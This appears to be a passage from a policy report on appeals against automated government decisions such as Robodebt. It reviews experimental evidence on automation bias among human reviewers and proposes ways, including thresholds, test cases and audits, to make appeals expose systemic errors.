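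Carney draws on public administration research on "administrative burden", which includes the work of learning about a procedure and complying with it, and the stress of doing both. This burden tends to be heaviest for people with the least money, education and experience of dealing with officials. Errors in a welfare system therefore affect the people who are least able to appeal them.

In his economic case for appeals, Shavell assumes that people can tell when a decision is wrong. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the software had calculated the debt, so even if the shop assistant knew she had reported her income honestly, she might not have known what to dispute. Many people paid. The tribunal's 431 decisions amount to about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

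An appeal procedure can also make a bad system look fairer than it is. A minister can point to the tribunal and the low number of challenges as if they proved the debts were correct.

### How appeals could work as an alarm

The objection is right that appeals alone are not enough, but Carney, at the Australian tribunal, identified the error within six months of the scheme's national launch, in a procedure that was free for the applicant. If the department had acted on that ruling, it could have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts. One person's appeal can expose an error that affects many others, as long as someone outside the agency hears the appeal and the agency has to respond. In Michigan the problem started earlier, because people who didn't receive a notice couldn't appeal.

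The cheapest improvement is to count the results of appeals and publish them. The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report to their senior executives every quarter on how often the tribunal overturns their decisions, how many cases they settle and what themes emerge. Publishing these figures, broken down by the reason for each reversal, would help more. A total of forty reversed debts could mean only that forty people had lost their payslips, but it would have been hard for a minister to explain forty debts reversed because the department had no evidence except an average.

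A legislature could also set a threshold at which the agency must suspend the system. For example, once at least 20 appeals on the same ground have been decided and more than half have succeeded, the software may not issue further decisions of that kind until officials have re-decided a random sample. Robodebt would have crossed this threshold at some point, perhaps as early as 2017, since 79% of the 545 tribunal decisions on averaging went against the practice.

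The sample of unappealed debts matters because a high reversal rate on appeal can be a false alarm, as with the Medicare Advantage denials, most of which were probably defensible. If officials re-decide 200 of these debts, the agency can reasonably restart the software if four were wrong, but not if 150 were. The agency would also have to count every case it concedes as a reversal. Otherwise it could stay below the threshold by conceding to anyone likely to win.

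Binding test cases would address the problem of a department that loses a case but keeps using the same method. Once a senior panel had rejected a method, the agency would have to stop using it for everyone or appeal within a fixed time, and it couldn't collect disputed debts of that kind in the meantime. Tax offices in Germany already put similar objections on hold while a court decides a test case. The panel would also need the power to answer the legal question even after the agency had cancelled the applicant's debt, a tactic the department tried in *Masterton*. Courts are usually reluctant to decide a dispute that no longer exists, but a tribunal whose job includes improving administration has a good reason to do so.

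The agency should then reopen similar decisions without waiting for anyone to ask. This is easier with software than with human officials, because a database can usually list everyone to whom the program applied the rejected rule. Australia refunded 381,000 people, most of whom can't have appealed, and Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings. Both acted years late and under pressure from lawsuits, but they showed that reopening decisions on this scale is practical. Reopening a decision should never leave a person worse off, or someone might receive a new bill because somebody else won an appeal.

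These devices work best when the error is a rule that people can state. A tribunal could reject averaging in a sentence, and the department would have known exactly which debts to cancel. If a machine-learning model had estimated the shop assistant's income from hundreds of factors, a reviewer might have found only that the estimate was wrong in her case. One such ruling would not be enough to identify who else was affected, so the agency would have had to compare many reversals, or check a random sample of decisions, to find out whose incomes the model was estimating wrongly.

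## Experiments on people who review machine decisions

In experiments, experts often accept a machine's wrong answer, even those with long experience or training in AI. Most of these experiments are more like approving a decision before it takes effect than reviewing an appeal. The participant sees the machine's suggestion while making a first decision, nobody has objected to it, and no new evidence arrives. Reviewers might catch more mistakes in an appeal because the appellant points them out, but no published experiment seems to test this.

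### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

The best-known figures come from radiology. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, looked on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which helped to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists' own ratings were correct.

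| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against performance with right suggestions, which may have helped, rather than against performance without any suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

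Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. These numbers are too small to show that experts are immune to this effect.

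Radiologists also tend to miss what the software has missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they find, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave an all-clear. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking. An appellant could help by telling the reviewer where to look.

Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers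 had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other group. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The result still raises doubts about the British and Colorado rules on human review, which rely heavily on training.

Caseworkers do work that is closer to the official decisions people appeal. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client may deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many of these were correct:

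- With suggestions that were 96–100% accurate, caseworkers got 76% right.
- With suggestions that were 53–73% accurate, they got 57% right.
- On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.
- On hard questions, they got only 65% right even if every suggestion was correct.

The caseworkers therefore followed bad advice and rejected good advice in the same test. Both mistakes matter in practice because real tools give both right and wrong answers. One company's chatbot for such caseworkers was 85% accurate on the study's questions, and the leading model on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a different set of food-stamp questions, scores about 77%.

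Judges seem to defer less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. In the first randomised trial in real courts, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of judges who had no scores. In Virginia, the scores influenced sentencing less over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance.

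The difference may come from the tool as much as from the judge. A risk score is only a number, whereas a language model gives fluent reasons. Judges also have to sign their decisions and may have to defend them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different kinds of training, with or without an AI assistant. Judges trained specifically on the tool used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. This suggests that training may work better if it teaches people which tasks to give the software instead of warning them to be careful. Courts with more judges who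 had this training resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly, though that is weak evidence of quality. The judges were also using AI for their own work, not reviewing its decisions.

### How citations make a wrong answer convincing

A reviewer needs to see the software's reasons to find a mistake in them, but seeing them can also lead her to accept the mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin diseases. Each physician answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the medical texts it cited. After judging whether each text supported CORA's answer, the physician could change her own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

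In 48 cases, the physician's initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. A cited text could be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

These numbers are small, and causation may partly run in the other direction, since physicians who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Other evidence suggests that explanations are a poor safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

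Checking that citations exist would have exposed the invented cases in the Quebec award, but CORA's sources were real. A reviewer would have to read them and decide whether they prove the point. That job is much easier when an appellant disputes one source.

### Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

If a machine's answer sways reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other wrote down its own answers before seeing the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two.

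The AI-first group scored 85%. The AI-second group scored 75% before it saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterward. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did about 9% better. But the AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mostly shows that seeing good advice early does no harm. It doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong.

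The order could still matter if committing to an answer made people keep it when they were right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. The table shows how often they moved to the correct or the wrong side of a 25% threshold. The other rows come from the studies of skin diseases and diagnosis.

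| Study | What changed after the expert saw the AI's answer | For the better | For the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Answers to questions about skin diseases | 110 | 23 |
| Everett and colleagues | Scores for the diagnosis and next steps | 52 | 12 |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Estimates of tumour cells | 29 | 38 |

In all three studies, some experts committed to a right answer and then gave it up. Whether changing answers helps overall depends on how often the machine is right when it disagrees with the expert.

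Appeals are harder than these tests in this respect because the machine's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases a reviewer sees. In the first invented system at the start of this report, the software was right in 90% of all its decisions but in only 90 of the 190 that people appealed, so a reviewer who expected it to be right nine times out of ten would trust it far too much.

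In a fresh review, the reviewer can write a provisional decision from the evidence and the appellant's account before she opens the software's score and reasons. She will know that the original decision went against the appellant, since people don't appeal decisions in their favour, but she can still work from the documents, as the German tax official does.

A reviewer applying a deferential standard has to start from the machine's answer, because she is looking for a defect in it. That gives the answer a psychological advantage as well as a legal one. She could reduce the psychological advantage by noting how she would have decided the case before applying the standard. Her notes would also show how many decisions she upheld despite thinking them wrong.

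Another person's answers can also influence a language model's output. In the trial with GPT-4, the model was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. When it already had those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. A reviewer who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore give it the evidence without her draft decision or the decision under appeal.

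### What affected people think of review

People don't necessarily find a system fairer because they can appeal. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several appeal designs for automated content moderation in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants rate the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants also objected to the use of automation, the aim of moderating content and the inconsistency of the system as a whole, objections that restoring one post wouldn't address.

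Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result for appeals in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made people more satisfied with the information they got, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

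The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the settings and measures differ. Someone who is refused a loan may see more point in an appeal than someone who already thinks Facebook will do what it wants. The null result for oversight is also compatible with the preference for human reviewers described earlier. A person may want a human to hear her appeal even if knowing that an employee supervises the software doesn't reassure her.

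Real appeals can disappoint people for simpler reasons. Lyons and colleagues report that Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Those who appealed complained that they got no instructions, no reply or no access to a human. Some who chose not to appeal hadn't known how or hadn't expected an answer.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that applicants for food benefits couldn't check how the office had calculated their benefits and didn't understand that they could challenge the amount even if their application was approved. For example, an applicant who received $100 too little each month might see only that she had been approved.

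Opinions, including those of staff, are a poor measure of whether review works. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool for unemployment adjudicators in Colorado that drafts questions to claimants and employers. The adjudicators rated it highly, and its questions were much better than those in old case files. Both results suggested the tool worked, but in a randomised trial, adjudicators who had it worked no better or faster than a control group without it.

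### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they often accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a dubious algorithm on the ground that a human will catch its mistakes, then blame that human when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

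The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, raises similar concerns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Someone with formal authority to override the software may be afraid to do so because of the consequences if the software turns out to be right. The experiments above largely support both works, which are mainly about people who supervise a system as it runs.

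A defender of appeals can reply that the reviewer has an easier job because the appellant has picked out the case and explained what is wrong with it. The reviewer doesn't have to find a few errors among mostly correct outputs. If the widow with the broken hip mentions the stairs, the physician has a new fact and doesn't have to distrust the software in general.

The reply is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tests it. The closest is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again put errors into three of six recommendations. One group saw a warning light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, based on the judgment of three other language models. These warnings and ratings resemble an objection, but the group also saw ChatGPT's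 accuracy on a standard test. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations.

A warning about a particular case may therefore help. But these warnings came from models with no stake in the result, whereas an appellant wants to win and may object to a correct decision. The warnings also contained no new facts about the patient, and new facts may be the most useful part of an appeal.

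Robodebt suggests that hearing an objection is not enough to make reviewers reject a faulty automated decision. The department's own reviewers and the tribunal both heard from debtors, but the tribunal was more willing to reject income averaging, probably because it was independent and knew the law.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give reviewers the same set of automated decisions, half of them wrong, and randomly add nothing, a bare objection, or an objection with a new document to each file. Some of the objections would have to be mistaken. If bare objections made reviewers reverse correct and wrong decisions equally often, appellants would only be making reviewers more lenient. If reviewers reversed many more wrong decisions but few more correct ones, the reply to Green would have good support.

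Even that result would answer only half of Green's argument, because good appeals can still lend legitimacy to a bad system.

### When the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software may introduce errors when she overrules it. This is a realistic worry in medicine, where GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials in which physicians with AI didn't automatically do better than AI alone. Newer models outperform those in the trials, so the problem is likely to become more common.

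A less accurate reviewer can still be useful, depending on which cases reach her. Let *q* be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that she reverses, and *b* the share of right decisions that she reverses by mistake. Her review removes more errors than it adds if

*qa* > (1 − *q*)*b*.

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which only 100 are wrong, and that a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones (the numbers are invented). The result depends on who appeals:

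| Decisions reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 | 495 |
| 10% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones | 8 | About 5 |
| 10% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones | 8 | About 50 |

If a person checked every decision, she would add about six errors for each one she corrected. In the second row, appeals do slightly more good than harm because people with wrong decisions are more likely to appeal. This is a strong argument for appeals over universal human approval when the software is very accurate. But there is a risk in making appeals effortless. If a chatbot appealed for everyone, wrong decisions would no longer be appealed more often than correct ones, and careful reviewers would do more harm than good.

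The table counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If only people who were refused can appeal, the added errors are benefits given to people who shouldn't have received them. A society may reasonably accept 50 such errors to restore housing to eight families that wrongly lost it.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is no better on appealed cases than on others. She may do much better if the appellant brings new evidence, because software that is more accurate than she is on the original file can be less accurate once the file has changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly distinguish the recorded facts that a risk tool uses from the further facts that a judge can see.

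Extra information helps reviewers only if they know how to use it. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Subject expertise may be most valuable here because it helps reviewers tell which new facts matter.

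In some legal disputes, it isn't clear what counts as more accurate. *Judge AI* (2026) used a language model to repeat an experiment in which judges had decided a war crimes case. The original researchers had varied how strong the precedent was and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Like a group of law students, the model followed precedent more closely than the judges did. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated a second experiment, in which judges had again paid little attention to the law but hadn't been swayed by sympathy either.

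The model did better than the judges at reaching the result that precedent requires. But if judges should sometimes depart from precedent to avoid an injustice, some of their departures were not errors. An institution has to decide whether its reviewers should do this before it can measure whether they improve on the software.

### How to tell a correction from a new error

A reversal rate includes both a reviewer's corrections and her mistakes. To separate them, an institution should first record whether the appellant supplied new evidence. It can then rerun the same version of the software with that evidence included. If the software accepts the payroll applicant once her ten months at the builder's office are recorded as payroll experience, its result matches the reviewer's decision, and the original data were at fault.

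If the software and the reviewer still disagree, someone else has to decide which is right. A panel of experts could re-decide a random sample of such cases without knowing which decision was the software's and which was the reviewer's. The sample should include failed appeals, because otherwise the panel would miss errors that reviewers left in place. Ordinary official decisions are too unreliable to be the standard for correctness. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp refusals are incorrect.

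Later events can sometimes show whether a decision was right, but often only if the decision went one way. A bank can see whether borrowers repay the loans a reviewer granted, but not whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Studies of bail face the same problem, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one solution, which is to compare judges who differ in leniency but receive cases at random. An appeal body could compare its reviewers in the same way if it assigned cases randomly.

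Institutions also need to know whether reviewers are reading the files. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits to catch officials who approve AI recommendations too quickly to have checked them. Auditors should also look for quick reversals, since a reviewer who distrusts all software can be as careless as one who trusts it. Giving two reviewers the same appeal would show how much the result depends on the reviewer.

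The results could justify different standards of review for different appeals. Suppose the panel usually agrees with reviewers when there is new evidence, but with the software when both have the same file. The institution could then give the software's decision no weight when there is new evidence, and otherwise require the reviewer to identify a specific error in that decision.
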